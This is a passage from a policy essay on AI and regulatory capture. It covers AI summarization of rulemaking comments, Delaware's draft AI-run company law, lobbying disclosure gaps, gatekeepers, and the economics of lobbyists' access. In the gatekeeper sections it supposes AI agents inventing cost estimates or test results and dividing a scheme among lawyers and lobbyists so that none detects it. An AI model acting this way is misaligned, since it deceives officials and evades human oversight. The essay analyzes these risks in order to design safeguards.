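These benefits depend on what agencies do with the time they save. ProPublica reports that DOT has lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, since President Trump returned to office. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) describes the administration as working at cross-purposes by cutting staff while pursuing ambitious regulatory goals. An agency that replaces its experts with software may be able to process every comment but have no one who can judge whether a company's cost estimate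 is plausible.

Experienced officials may also remember things that are not in the comments, such as that a company exaggerated its costs last time or that three apparently independent groups share a funder. An official who sees only grouped arguments cannot easily use that knowledge. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, the commenter's identity barely changed the summaries. This is fair to a street vendor, but it could also help a firm with a history of false claims. A new AI-run firm would benefit too, because an official who never sees its name cannot discount its claims for coming from an unknown company.

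Software could restore some of this judgment by linking each argument to the original text, the people who made it and their past accuracy. It could track far more companies than any official can remember. Someone would first have to check old claims against what happened, and it is unclear whether any agency's tool does this.

Officials could also misuse the tools to ignore critics. In 2025 DOGE staff asked ChatGPT to judge, in fewer than 120 characters, whether humanities grants involved diversity programs that they wanted to cut. Jonathan Walter, a civil rights policy lawyer, told the July panel that officials could just as easily discard comments that mention race or gender, GovExec reports. An official who favored an industry could filter out comments from its opponents. Outsiders might be able to detect this from the instructions given to the software, but only if they could obtain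 them.

Whether automated reading helps or hinders capture probably depends on the kind of claim a comment makes. An official can judge a legal argument from its text, so better reading helps any commenter with a good argument. To judge a claim about private costs or unpublished tests, the official has to decide how far to trust the source, so a summary that omits the source helps firms that are willing to exaggerate.

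### When an agency cannot show its own reasoning

A rule that an agency writes quickly with AI may not last, because the agency must still be able to justify it in court. In August 2026, former federal officials warned that courts might overturn AI-assisted actions, according to SEJ's summary of the Bloomberg report. Lauren McFerran, who directs the AFL-CIO labor federation's technology institute, told the July panel that a court might struggle to review a decision if no one knew how the software reached its result.

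The Americans for Prosperity Foundation shares the concern even though it supports deregulation. In *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright*, it welcomes using AI to find outdated or unauthorized rules, but expects that a court could reject a final rule full of errors, even minor ones.

A post on Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, quotes a federal appeals court's warning that an agency may breach its duty to consider comments if it relies on "severely skewed staff summaries." An AI summary that omits a major objection could cause the same problem. The 90 air pollution rules that Wagner and colleagues studied drew an average of 22 significant issues each. If a tool had a 5% chance (an invented figure) of missing each of 22 issues, independently of the others, it would miss at least one about 68% of the time. A tool can therefore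 be accurate on most issues and still leave an agency open to a lawsuit.

The same post criticizes DOGE's plan to allow 12 minutes for a person to review each AI-generated proposal to remove a rule. It argues that an agency relying on such a cursory review would abandon its duty to deliberate and explain. Another post on Notice & Comment reports that skeptics fear AI tools could make rulemaking less transparent and its results biased and arbitrary.

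But using AI does not by itself make a rule unlawful. As a third post on Notice & Comment points out, agencies already hire contractors to read and summarize comments. AI mainly changes the scale and speed. Judges usually review an agency's published explanation and seldom ask how its staff arrived at it. If officials check the summary against the original comments and can defend the reasons in the final rule, a court may not care that software produced the first draft.

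A company that benefits from a hasty AI-drafted repeal could lose that benefit in court, because repealing a rule generally requires the same procedure and reasoned explanation as issuing one. A union or nonprofit that opposed the repeal could use AI to find a serious objection that the agency failed to answer.

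## The lobbyists, lawyers and executives an AI-run firm still needs

An AI-run firm can send an agency a comment, and the agency's software can summarize it, before anyone on either side reads it. But the firm still needs people for some of its dealings with government, either because the law requires them or because they have contacts that an AI agent lacks. Quinn reports that more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are registered in Delaware, where a draft law shows how few people a state might require.

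### The people in Delaware's draft

The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft from June 2, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), which an AI agent would manage without routine human supervision. Its single owner would have to keep it adequately funded but would not normally be liable for its debts. AICs would start in a regulatory sandbox, a trial in which the state supervises companies and can exempt them from some of its rules. Only companies and other legal entities could apply, so at first no AIC would belong directly to an individual.

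The member would have to name a living human being as its "member representative". The representative would receive copies of lawsuits and official letters, and would accept the authority of Delaware's courts in cases about the AIC. The draft does not require the representative to review the agent's decisions, understand how it works or own any part of the business. An AIC would also need a registered agent, a business that accepts legal papers for other companies. The registered agent would need a Delaware office with a human manager usually present, and more than 50 clients that were not AICs, but it would not have to ask what the AIC was doing.

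An AIC could have any lawful purpose except banking, and it would not have to seek a profit. It could do whatever was necessary or convenient for that purpose, and nothing in the draft limits lobbying or political spending. A nonprofit AIC could apparently exist only to lobby. The sandbox committee could attach conditions to its approval, such as a ban on lobbying, though a ban on political spending might face the usual constitutional objections.

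The draft lets an AIC sue in its own name, but only the member may start a case to enforce the AIC's rights. An agent would therefore need the member's agreement to challenge a regulation, and it is unclear whether the member could agree in advance to every case. Supporters have described the power to sue more broadly than the draft does. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, its principal author, told Spotlight Delaware that agents might even file and defend lawsuits.

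The draft also addresses how to prove what an AI agent intended, by presuming that it intended its actions and any consequences a sensible person would have foreseen. This could help someone suing an AIC in Delaware, but it would not bind a federal court deciding whether an offer to an official was a bribe. The agent would have to record its every action, and state officials could inspect the records. Records the state obtained would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law, so officials might learn of an AIC's lobbying plans while reporters could not.

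### Waivers, drafters and objections

An AIC might not need to change a state rule, because its owner could apply for an exemption and list the rules it wanted the state to waive. Criminal and consumer protection laws would still apply. Unless the agency responsible for a rule vetoed the waiver, a committee of ten voting members would decide, usually within 30 days, and no one could appeal. The Secretary of State would chair the committee and appoint two of its members, and the governor would appoint two people with experience in AI, who could come from the industry. The attorney general would also have a seat. The draft has no conflict-of-interest rule of its own, though other state ethics rules may apply. A well-connected lobbyist could be very useful to an applicant, because the committee is small and meets over confidential records.

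The proposal came out of the state's AI commission. According to Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025), a subcommittee chaired by Patrick Callahan worked on it alongside a group formed by the Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez. Zeberkiewicz is a corporate lawyer at the Wilmington firm Richards, Layton & Finger. Norm Ai, which makes AI agents for legal and compliance work, leads a public-private partnership to develop the framework for industry's part in the plan. Norm Ai's founder, John Nay, ran the early test of AI as a corporate lobbyist.

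Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* that businesses will use autonomous agents whatever the law says. In their view, giving an agent its own company would make its conduct traceable and give people someone to sue, whereas a ban would push the activity offshore. Delaware also has a financial interest. Company taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, and each AIC would pay an annual tax of $1,000. Spotlight Delaware could not establish whether any large company had asked for the proposal. When the investor Mark Cuban wrote in April that a state should let people form companies using AI agents, Governor Matt Meyer replied "On it!" and linked to the sandbox project. This shows that industry took part, but it is far from enough to show capture, since the state had its own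 reasons to want the fees.

Representative James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Meyer on October 26. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that Comer asked for documents about safety assessments and industry involvement, and warned that his inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. He was mainly concerned that the plan could protect owners and investors from liability for an AI agent's harmful actions. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, also thought this protection was too generous.

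The shield would not protect a member who used the AIC to commit fraud or willfully break the law, or who allowed business that the member should have known was outside the AIC's stated purpose. The member could also lose protection if the AIC had too little capital. But even greatly weakening the shield would do little to prevent regulatory capture, because a company does not owe anybody money for lawfully persuading an agency to relax a safety rule.

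Meyer's office said it was reviewing Comer's letter. Comer will lose the chairmanship when Democrats take control of the House in January. *House Democrat warns 13 Trump allies to save their records* (Sprunt, 2026) names Robert Garcia as the incoming chair, but it is unclear whether he will continue the inquiry. No one had introduced the bill in the legislature as of November 19. Spotlight Delaware expects it to be introduced in 2027, and it would need three-fifths of each house to pass. The sandbox would last 30 months, though Patibanda-Sanchez hopes to move AICs into permanent law if the trial goes well.

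### Argentina's company without owners

Argentina's government has gone further in one respect by sending Congress a bill that would create a "non-human corporation" able to operate without any human shareholders. But Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* that even the most autonomous form would need two human roles: a legal representative to perform any act that needs a person's signature, and a promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation.

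The two proposals would therefore put pressure on people at different times. Argentina's promoter would have a strong reason to examine the company before it opened, but a weaker one afterwards if, as the description suggests, the liability does not extend to later obligations. The promoter might have nothing at risk if an AI agent devised an illegal lobbying campaign in the company's third year. Delaware's member would have money in the company throughout, but that member could be another company, and the human representative would not be liable simply for holding the post.

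### Who has to register as a lobbyist

Neither proposal would stop an AI-run firm from contacting officials itself. The US Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires many federal lobbyists to register, but it was written for people. It defines a lobbyist as an *individual* whom a client pays for services that include more than one lobbying contact, and it excludes anyone who spends less than 20% of their working time for that client on lobbying over three months. Lobbying contacts include emails to members of Congress, their staff and senior executive-branch officials.

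As in the election rules, "individual" most naturally means a human being. A federal appeals court read the word that way in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), which held that an AI system cannot be an inventor under US patent law. An AI agent could therefore probably email every office in Congress without being a lobbyist, and a firm with no human lobbyists would apparently have nothing to register. No court seems to have considered the question. Someone who directed the agent closely and sent the emails in their own name might still count as a lobbyist.

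The 20% threshold could also let some human lobbyists stop registering. Suppose a consultant works 100 hours for a client in three months, spending 10 hours talking to officials, 20 preparing for those conversations and 70 on other work. Preparation counts as lobbying, so the consultant spends 30% of the time lobbying and has to register. If an AI agent takes over the preparation, the consultant still talks to officials for 10 hours, but that is only 12.5% of the remaining 80 hours, so the consultant no longer has to register.

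The studies of connected lobbyists relied on these registrations and the spending reports that follow them. If firms move their routine contacts to AI agents, the public record could show less lobbying while officials receive more of it. Congress could fix this by requiring companies to report contacts made by software as well as by people. Companies would still not have to report comments they file in response to an agency's published notice, because the law does not treat those as lobbying contacts.

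### Why a company needs a lawyer in court

An AI-run firm has much less freedom in federal court, where a corporation may appear only through a licensed lawyer. That rule was already nearly two centuries old when the Supreme Court cited it in *Rowland v. California Men's Colony* (1993) to help explain why an association of prisoners could not sue without paying court fees. The Court held that only human beings could qualify for the fee waiver.

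Courts apply the rule even to a company with one owner. Owners may represent themselves in disputes about their own rights, but a regulation that costs a company money usually injures the company rather than the owner. An AIC that wanted to challenge a federal rule would need its member to start the case and a lawyer to conduct it. An AI agent could not hold a law license, but it could write the first draft of every document.

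This requirement does not apply to comments on proposed rules. Agencies can also let non-lawyers represent companies in some hearings. An agency might one day let an AI agent do so, particularly in disputes too small to justify a lawyer's fee, but courts would be slower to allow it because they rely on lawyers' duties to the court as well as their skill.

### When one person can stop a scheme

A lobbyist or lawyer the firm needs can also refuse to help it. In a 1986 article on gatekeepers, the law professor Reinier Kraakman examined when a professional's refusal can prevent a client's misconduct. Roughly, the misconduct must depend on the professional's help, the professional must be able to detect it, and the professional must have more to lose by helping than by refusing.

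A connected lobbyist meets these conditions for only part of the work. The firm needs the lobbyist to arrange a private conversation with a senator, but not to email the senator's office or file a comment. The lobbyist hears what the firm wants and can ask for evidence, but seldom sees its internal records. If an AI agent invented a cost estimate, the lobbyist might repeat it in good faith. But going along with the firm can be expensive. In the earlier example, losing one senator's trust cost a lobbyist about half a million dollars, far more than most single fees. The lobbyists with the best contacts, whom the firm needs most, have the most to lose and so are the most likely to be careful.

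The firm needs a lawyer for a lawsuit. Lawyers must make a reasonable inquiry before signing a court document, and they can lose their licenses for helping a client commit fraud. But a lawyer who checks the citations and the legal argument may learn nothing about how the firm obtained its evidence. For example, the firm could supply test results that an AI agent invented, and the lawyer might have no technical reason to doubt them. Lawyers are therefore better able to stop a baseless lawsuit than to catch carefully prepared false evidence.

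A nominal executive, who holds a company office while an AI system makes the decisions, is the weakest gatekeeper of the three. An AI-run firm organized as an ordinary Delaware corporation must have at least one human director. A director with access to the AI system's logs could detect more than any outside lobbyist or lawyer, but only by reading them. Officials don't have to trust the director and the job requires no license, so the firm can hire someone with little reputation to lose, and may prefer to.

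An AI agent can also make detection harder by dividing the work. One lawyer could form a company, a consultant could recruit supporters, and a lobbyist could deliver their letters, without any of the three learning that the supporters did not exist. Human managers can divide a scheme this way too, but they need time to coordinate it and may confide in a colleague. Investigators could trace the whole scheme through the firm's logs, but only if they knew to ask for them.

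Gatekeepers mostly stop acts that are illegal or could ruin the gatekeepers themselves, but most forms of regulatory capture are legal. A lawyer who helps a client win a weaker safety standard may consider this good work. An AI-run firm's need for human help therefore makes bribery and forged comments riskier, but it does not hinder many other forms of capture.

### Asking someone else

If a lobbyist refuses, a firm can look for another. An AI agent could approach dozens in an afternoon, and the United States has more than a million lawyers. If each professional independently had a 90% chance of refusing, a firm that asked 20 would have about an 88% chance of finding at least one who agreed.

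The firm also reveals its plans to each person it asks. The table shows the chance that a firm finds a willing professional before anybody reports it, if it keeps asking until one or the other happens. The percentages are invented, and the firm is assumed never to run out of people to ask.

| Professionals who refuse | No refuser reports the firm | 5% of refusers report it | 20% of refusers report it |
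|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 95% | 83% |
| 90% | 100% | 69% | 36% |
| 99% | 100% | 17% | 5% |

If the professionals who refuse to help the firm never report it, the firm can keep asking until someone agrees, even if 99% of the profession is honest. If even a few report it, the firm is much more likely to be reported before it finds help, provided that most professionals refuse. Lawyers must generally keep what a potential client tells them confidential, with exceptions for some crimes and frauds, so they may often not report the firm. Lobbyists have no equivalent professional duty, though a contract may require them to keep quiet. Legislators could encourage reporting with rewards, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does when it pays whistleblowers a share of large penalties.

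Instead of describing an illegal plan to 20 strangers, a clever agent might ask each one a harmless question and infer from the answer who would cooperate, or hire someone honest and hide the plan from them. Lobbyists are also harder to replace than the table implies, because only a few may know the official whose help the firm needs. If those few all refuse, the firm cannot get the same access from anyone else.

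### An owner to hold responsible or a person in control

These limits raise the question of what the law should require of the people connected to an AI-run firm. Werbach argues in *Agents, Inc* that existing tort, contract and agency law is not enough by itself to make AI agents accountable. The law also needs ways to identify who is responsible, trace what caused a harm, establish who had authority and ensure that money is available to pay for the harm.

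Some legal scholars propose meeting these needs with an "Algorithmic Corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. The A-corp would tie AI agents' actions to a human owner. It is also meant to solve the problem of telling agents apart, since a program can copy itself, change models or split a task among thousands of instances. The scholars expect agents to organize themselves into lasting companies with consistent goals, so courts could deal with the company without deciding which instance did what.

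In *The Rights Monster* (November 2026), Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre call for an AI-run company to have a human in real control, not just an owner, and warn of such companies multiplying. The disagreement matters for capture because an owner can collect the profits from a weaker rule without learning how the company obtained it. A person in real control would have to know about the campaign for that rule and could stop it. An A-corp would make it easier to find out whom the campaign benefited, but perhaps only after the rule had changed.

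A company that waits for a person to approve every purchase loses much of the advantage of an AI manager. A law could instead require human approval only for certain acts, such as paying a lobbyist, offering an official a job, spending money on an election or filing a lawsuit. These are rare enough for a person to consider properly. The text prepared for the Delaware General Assembly already reserves the decision to sue for the member. Applicants must also swear that they can shut down their AI agent, but this gives them control only if they pay attention to what it does.

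The draft does little to limit the number of AICs. An AIC may not own another AIC directly, but one member could own any number of them. An AIC might also be able to own another through an ordinary company, because the draft does not clearly forbid this. During the trial, the committee would examine an application for each new business idea, which should keep the numbers low. If anyone could later form an AIC, 100 of them would cost only $100,000 a year in tax, plus filing fees and the capital that each had to hold.

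An operator with 100 companies could use them to file 100 comments that seemed independent, start a trade association or supply new plaintiffs for lawsuits. Each certificate of formation would publicly name the AIC's member, so an official could connect companies with the same owner. The operator could avoid that by giving each AIC a different limited liability company as its member, because Delaware does not require limited liability companies to name their owners in public filings. The draft would then connect an AI agent's actions to an owner without necessarily revealing a human one, which is less than the A-corp is supposed to achieve. Requiring each AIC to disclose the people who ultimately own or control it would solve more of the problem than limiting the number of companies per member.

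### People paid to take the blame

A requirement for a human in control could also create a market for people who only appear to be in control. Company-service firms in several countries already supply nominee directors, who hold the office but follow someone else's instructions. An AI-run firm could hire one with the same kind of job posting Luna used to staff its shop.

Suppose a representative charges each of 50 companies $500 a month, earning $300,000 a year. Refusing one suspicious client costs the representative $6,000 a year. If that client has a 1% annual chance of getting the representative into trouble, refusal is worthwhile only if the trouble would cost more than $600,000. A representative with few savings could not pay such a penalty, so a larger fine would make no difference. The threat of prison might deter them, but most serious crimes require some knowledge or intent, which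 gives the representative a reason to learn as little as possible.

US law does not always accept ignorance as an excuse. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over food stored in a rodent-infested warehouse, because his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation. Prosecutors did not have to prove intent. He was fined $250. A nominal executive might argue that an AI system had all the authority. A legislature could remove that defense by giving the executive the legal power to stop the company and a duty to use it.

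The representative would still need time to do the job. Andon Market's manager makes dozens of decisions a day. If one person represented 50 companies that each made 40, they would be responsible for 2,000 decisions a day, and reading about each for a minute would take more than 33 hours. With three companies, it would take two hours. Delaware's draft does not limit how many AICs one person may represent. A limit would make supervision possible and raise the price of hiring a representative, since each could serve fewer clients, but someone paid to approve everything could still do so without reading any of it.

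## Whether cheap AI labor makes personal relationships more valuable

A firm can hire almost anyone as its legal representative, but few people can get a particular senator to take a call. If influence requires both analysis and access, and AI gives every firm a good brief, firms should compete harder for the few people who can get a brief read, and pay them more. Their price may not rise if good analysis can replace access, or if other people can provide the same access.

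### When cheap analysis raises the price of access

Economists use production functions to describe how inputs combine. A common one, applied to lobbying, is

influence = (½*A*^ρ + ½*R*^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ,

where *A* is hours of analysis and *R* is hours of access through someone the official knows. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily buyers switch between the two when their relative prices change. If σ is ½ and analysis becomes 1% cheaper relative to access, buyers use only about 0.5% more analysis for each hour of access, because analysis does little on its own. If σ is 2, they use about 2% more.

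Suppose connected lobbyists can sell at most 1,000 hours of access a year, and their clients spend $1 million a year on influence. At first, access and analysis each cost $500 an hour, and clients buy 1,000 hours of each. AI then cuts the price of analysis to $50 an hour.

| | Before AI | Complements (σ = ½) | Substitutes (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of analysis bought | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
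| Price of an hour of access | $500 | $800 | $200 |
| Influence (before AI = 100) | 100 | 160 | 625 |

Amending a bill is probably closer to the complements case, because even a perfect draft needs a legislator to sponsor it. Clients use the money they save on analysis to bid for the same 1,000 hours of access, and even free analysis could at most double their influence. Commenting on a proposed rule is closer to the substitutes case, because the agency must consider a good objection no matter who sends it. A firm can therefore replace some meetings with better documents, which makes access less valuable.

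The results also depend on the assumption that the budget is fixed. In the complements case, access would become cheaper if clients cut their total spending below about $658,000. In the substitutes case, it would become more expensive only if they spent more than $5.5 million. The price of access can therefore rise even when analysis is a fairly good substitute for it, if cheaper influence leads clients to buy much more influence.

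No one seems to have estimated σ for lobbying. The earlier finding that clients pay more consistently for connections than for expertise shows that access was already scarce, but it doesn't show whether cheap analysis makes it scarcer.

### Lobbyists with more time for meetings

Research on automation offers a related reason to expect connected people to gain. In Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, one failed step ruins the whole product. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes the economist David Autor's conclusion that automating some steps makes the remaining human steps more valuable.

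Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that workers can spend the time automation saves them on the tasks they still do. In their model, a product's quality is the qualities of its tasks multiplied together. Suppose a lobbyist splits a 40-hour week equally between preparation and meetings, and the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it. The quality of the week's work is 20 × 20 = 400. If an AI agent does the preparation at a quality of 15, the lobbyist can spend all 40 hours on meetings, and the quality of the week's work rises to 15 × 40 = 600. Although the agent's preparation is worse than the lobbyist's, using it improves the week's work as long as its quality is above 10.

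Gans and Goldfarb conclude that partial automation can raise workers' income. They also warn that measures of the average share of a job AI can do will overstate job losses when tasks depend on one another. AI might do 80% of a lobbyist's tasks and still make the lobbyist more valuable, if the other 20% limits what the client can achieve.

Lobbying fits this model imperfectly. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, illustrates the model with a cook, who has to follow the whole recipe. But a lobbyist with a weak brief may still succeed if the official is an old friend, and a strong comment can succeed without any lobbyist.

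Another assumption in the model is that meetings remain human work. Demirer, Horton and colleagues find that AI is more likely to perform a step when it already performs the steps next to it. If a firm's agent writes the briefing and the follow-up letter, and an official's agent reads both, the two offices may come to handle routine questions without a meeting. Private negotiation would probably change more slowly, because an official may not want a record of it.

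High pay gives firms another reason to automate a task. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2024) show in *Automation and Rent Dissipation* that automation targets jobs that pay workers more than they could earn elsewhere, and eliminates much of that extra pay. If a lobbyist charges $800 for an introduction, clients have a strong incentive to find another way to reach the official.

### Why access might become cheaper

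Officials may need lobbyists less once they have AI tools of their own. Agility PR's *2026 Media Habits Report* (2026) describes a survey by the lobbying firm Avoq in which 96% of Washington policy insiders reported using AI daily. This does not show that they use it instead of lobbyists' advice. But lobbyists often earn access by being useful, for example by drafting a speech or explaining a tax provision. If software can do that work, an official has less reason to return a lobbyist's call. Cheap AI analysis would then make some relationships less valuable, especially those based on help rather than friendship or loyalty.

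Cheap analysis may also let outsiders compete with established firms. A small company that can't afford a policy staff can now use AI to find the paragraph in a rule that hurts it and write a serious objection. The company won't need a lobbyist if the agency accepts the objection, but it may hire one if the agency doesn't, which adds to the demand for access.

Higher prices should attract more intermediaries. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effect on the whole economy, finds that tasks AI cannot do hold back growth less when workers can move into them quickly. Entry into lobbying is easy in some respects. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology industry group, told Bloomberg Government that if you had lobbied on technology policy, you had "probably rebranded yourself as an AI lobbyist" (*AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts*, 2025). But rebranding does not give a lobbyist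 a relationship with a committee chair. The number of people who used to work for a particular senator grows only when staff leave that senator's office, though higher pay elsewhere could persuade them to leave sooner.

Lobbyists could also earn less in total while charging more per hour. Clients often pay a monthly retainer that covers routine monitoring as well as access. *The Lobbyist's AI Moment* (2026), from the trade news service Gongwer, warns that AI could erode the reasons clients keep lobbyists on retainer. A client that used to pay $15,000 a month might do its own monitoring and hire a lobbyist four times a year at $20,000 each time. Its annual bill would fall from $180,000 to $80,000, even if each introduction cost more.

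### The lobbying boom

Lobbying has grown quickly since AI became widespread. Bloomberg Government's *Top Lobbying Firms* (2026) reports record federal lobbying spending of $5.3 billion in 2025. Outside lobbying firms received $2.84 billion of it, up 26% from the year before, the largest rise in the 11 years of data. In-house spending grew more slowly, from about $2.2 billion to $2.4 billion.

The table combines those spending figures with lobbyist counts from *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen.

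| Year | Federal lobbyists | Lobbyists reporting AI work | Total spending | Spending per lobbyist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12,663 | 1,332 | $4.2 billion | $332,000 |
| 2023 | 12,913 | 2,210 | $4.3 billion | $333,000 |
| 2024 | 13,028 | 3,101 | $4.5 billion | $345,000 |
| 2025 | 13,699 | 3,570 | $5.3 billion | $387,000 |

The 12% rise in spending per lobbyist in 2025 is weak evidence that AI is making connected people more valuable. Spending per lobbyist grew more slowly than inflation for two years after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, then jumped when Donald Trump returned to office. AI tools also improved a great deal in 2025, so the timing does not rule out an effect. But spending per registered lobbyist could rise even if no one's fees changed, because people who use AI to prepare may fall below the 20% threshold for registering.

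Much of the growth went to firms with ties to the president. Ballard Partners, whose founder has raised money for Trump, increased its revenue from $19.6 million to $88.3 million. Checkmate Government Relations, whose managing partner hunts with Donald Trump Jr., went from $70,000 to $22.2 million. Bloomberg Government lists seven firms with close ties to the president, and their combined revenue rose by about $202 million, roughly a third of the total increase for outside firms. Avoq, a bipartisan firm, lost about 6% of its revenue, though its staff presumably knew as much about policy as before.

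This is good evidence that clients will pay for access, but a change of government can explain it without AI. Trump prefers to negotiate case by case, so companies wanted someone who could reach him. Reported lobbying of the White House and the Executive Office of the President rose by more than 70%. Lobbyists told Bloomberg Government that tariffs were the largest source of new business, and that the 2025 tax law also brought in work.

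AI also gives companies something new to lobby about. Lobbying firms received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Even if all of that had been new, it would explain only about 22% of the rise in outside firms' revenue. The $130 million figure can include fees for other issues listed on the same form, but it leaves out in-house lobbying and advice that clients need not disclose. Tanglis and O'Grady's count of AI lobbyists is also broad, because it includes anyone who reported lobbying on AI, data centers or autonomous vehicles even once in a year.

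Growth continued in 2026, though not at every lobbying firm. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) reports more than $53 million in AI-related revenue for the first quarter, up 36% from a year earlier, and more than 100 first-time lobbying clients. Those figures imply about $39 million in the first quarter of 2025. Bloomberg Government had called a lower figure, $37.2 million in the last quarter of that year, a record, so the two analyses probably counted differently. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying, 61% more than a year earlier (POGO, *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, 2026). Meta alone spent $5.9 million (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). But Law360's *Firms See Mixed Q3 Lobbying Results Ahead Of Midterms* reports record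 revenue at some lobbying firms that quarter and lower federal lobbying revenue at others.

These companies want to influence rules about AI, so they would need lobbyists even if no lobbyist used AI. The totals therefore reflect demand for lobbying about AI, the change of government, and any effect of AI on lobbyists' own work. Only the last is relevant to whether relationships are becoming more valuable.

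### Lobbying firms' own use of AI

Lobbying firms mostly describe AI as a way to save time on research. Lobbyists in Canada said that AI saves time but cannot replace strategy or relationships (Cnockaert, *AI in lobbying*, 2026). In the related field of US political consulting, the share of consultants using AI at work at least daily rose from 34% in 2025 to 57% in 2026, according to AAPC's *2026 Member Survey* (2026).

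Public Policy Holding Company owns several lobbying firms. In Insider Monkey's *Public Policy Holding Company, Inc. Common Stock Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), its chief executive, Stewart Hall, calls the business "fundamentally about relationships". He describes new tools that monitor laws and regulations in all 50 states and more than 100 foreign jurisdictions, so that staff can spend more time advising clients. His account is close to what Gans and Goldfarb's model predicts, but lobbying firms have a commercial reason to say that software can't replace their relationships.

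The company's accounts fit the prediction less well. Excluding acquisitions, its government relations business grew by 4% in 2025, and its profit margin stayed at about 45%. The much smaller compliance and insights business grew by 22%, and its margin rose from 48% to 55%, which the company partly credited to technology. If AI had already made access much more valuable, the government relations business should have shown some sign of it. But one company's results for one year are weak evidence, and its lobbyists may have lacked ties to the new administration.

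AI could also threaten researchers' jobs at lobbying firms more than lobbyists' jobs. A founding partner of Miller Wenhold Capitol Strategies told Law360 that he didn't think AI could replace lobbyists but worried about the jobs of people who do a lot of research. Junior researchers often become well-connected lobbyists, so firms that stop hiring them may have fewer people with contacts in ten years.

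### Who would collect the higher price

In the complements example, a client that once bought 10 hours each of analysis and access for $10,000 still spends $10,000 after analysis becomes cheaper. It now gets 40 hours of analysis for $2,000 and the same 10 hours of access for $8,000. Its rivals also have four times as much analysis, so its position against them may not improve. The connected lobbyist earns $3,000 more, which used to go to analysts.

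If cheap AI labor makes personal relationships more valuable, a small AI-run firm would be at a disadvantage, because its strength is AI labor, which everyone can now afford. A rich firm could outbid it for the best lobbyists, or keep them on retainer partly so that rivals cannot hire them.

The lobbyist may not keep all the gain, because the official's attention is the scarcest input. Lobbyists can compete for it with staff work and campaign money. Officials cannot legally sell it, but they can profit later by becoming lobbyists themselves. In the earlier example, a future job was worth an extra $390,000 to an official, and an 8% chance of detection was just enough to deter leniency. If more expensive access raised the salary in that job from $250,000 to $300,000, that extra value would rise to $590,000. An 8% chance of detection would no longer deter leniency, so cheap analysis could worsen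 a form of capture that AI does not perform.

### What evidence would show the effect

Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, argues that researchers must measure how workplaces divide up tasks after adopting AI, because they can't tell who gains just from knowing which tasks AI can do. To study lobbying this way, they would need records of how many hours staff spend on research and in meetings, and what clients pay for each, neither of which is in public filings.

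Researchers could still learn something from the filings by repeating older studies. Before modern AI, lobbyists lost 24% of their revenue when a senator they had worked for left office. If access has become more valuable relative to expertise, the loss should now be larger. Few senators leave each year, so a reliable answer would take time.

Democrats won control of Congress in the November 2026 midterms, and their takeover in January 2027 offers a quicker but rougher test. *K Street's partisan split persists in Q1* (Kunkel, 2026) reports that Ballard Partners earned $26.77 million in the first quarter of 2026, while the ten highest-earning Democratic-leaning firms earned $15.13 million combined. Democratic lobbyists should gain business when their party takes over, as lobbyists with ties to the winning party did before AI. The test is whether they gain more than in earlier changes of control,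 particularly on issues where analysis used to be expensive.

An experiment could test whether detailed briefs make personal introductions more or less valuable. Researchers could send meeting requests to legislators' offices, randomly varying whether a former staffer makes the introduction and whether a detailed brief is attached. If the brief raised the chance of a meeting by one percentage point without the introduction and by five points with it, the two would be complements, at least for getting a meeting, and AI-written briefs would make the former staffer's help more valuable. If the brief added five points without the introduction and only one with it, a firm with a good AI agent would have less reason to pay for the introduction.
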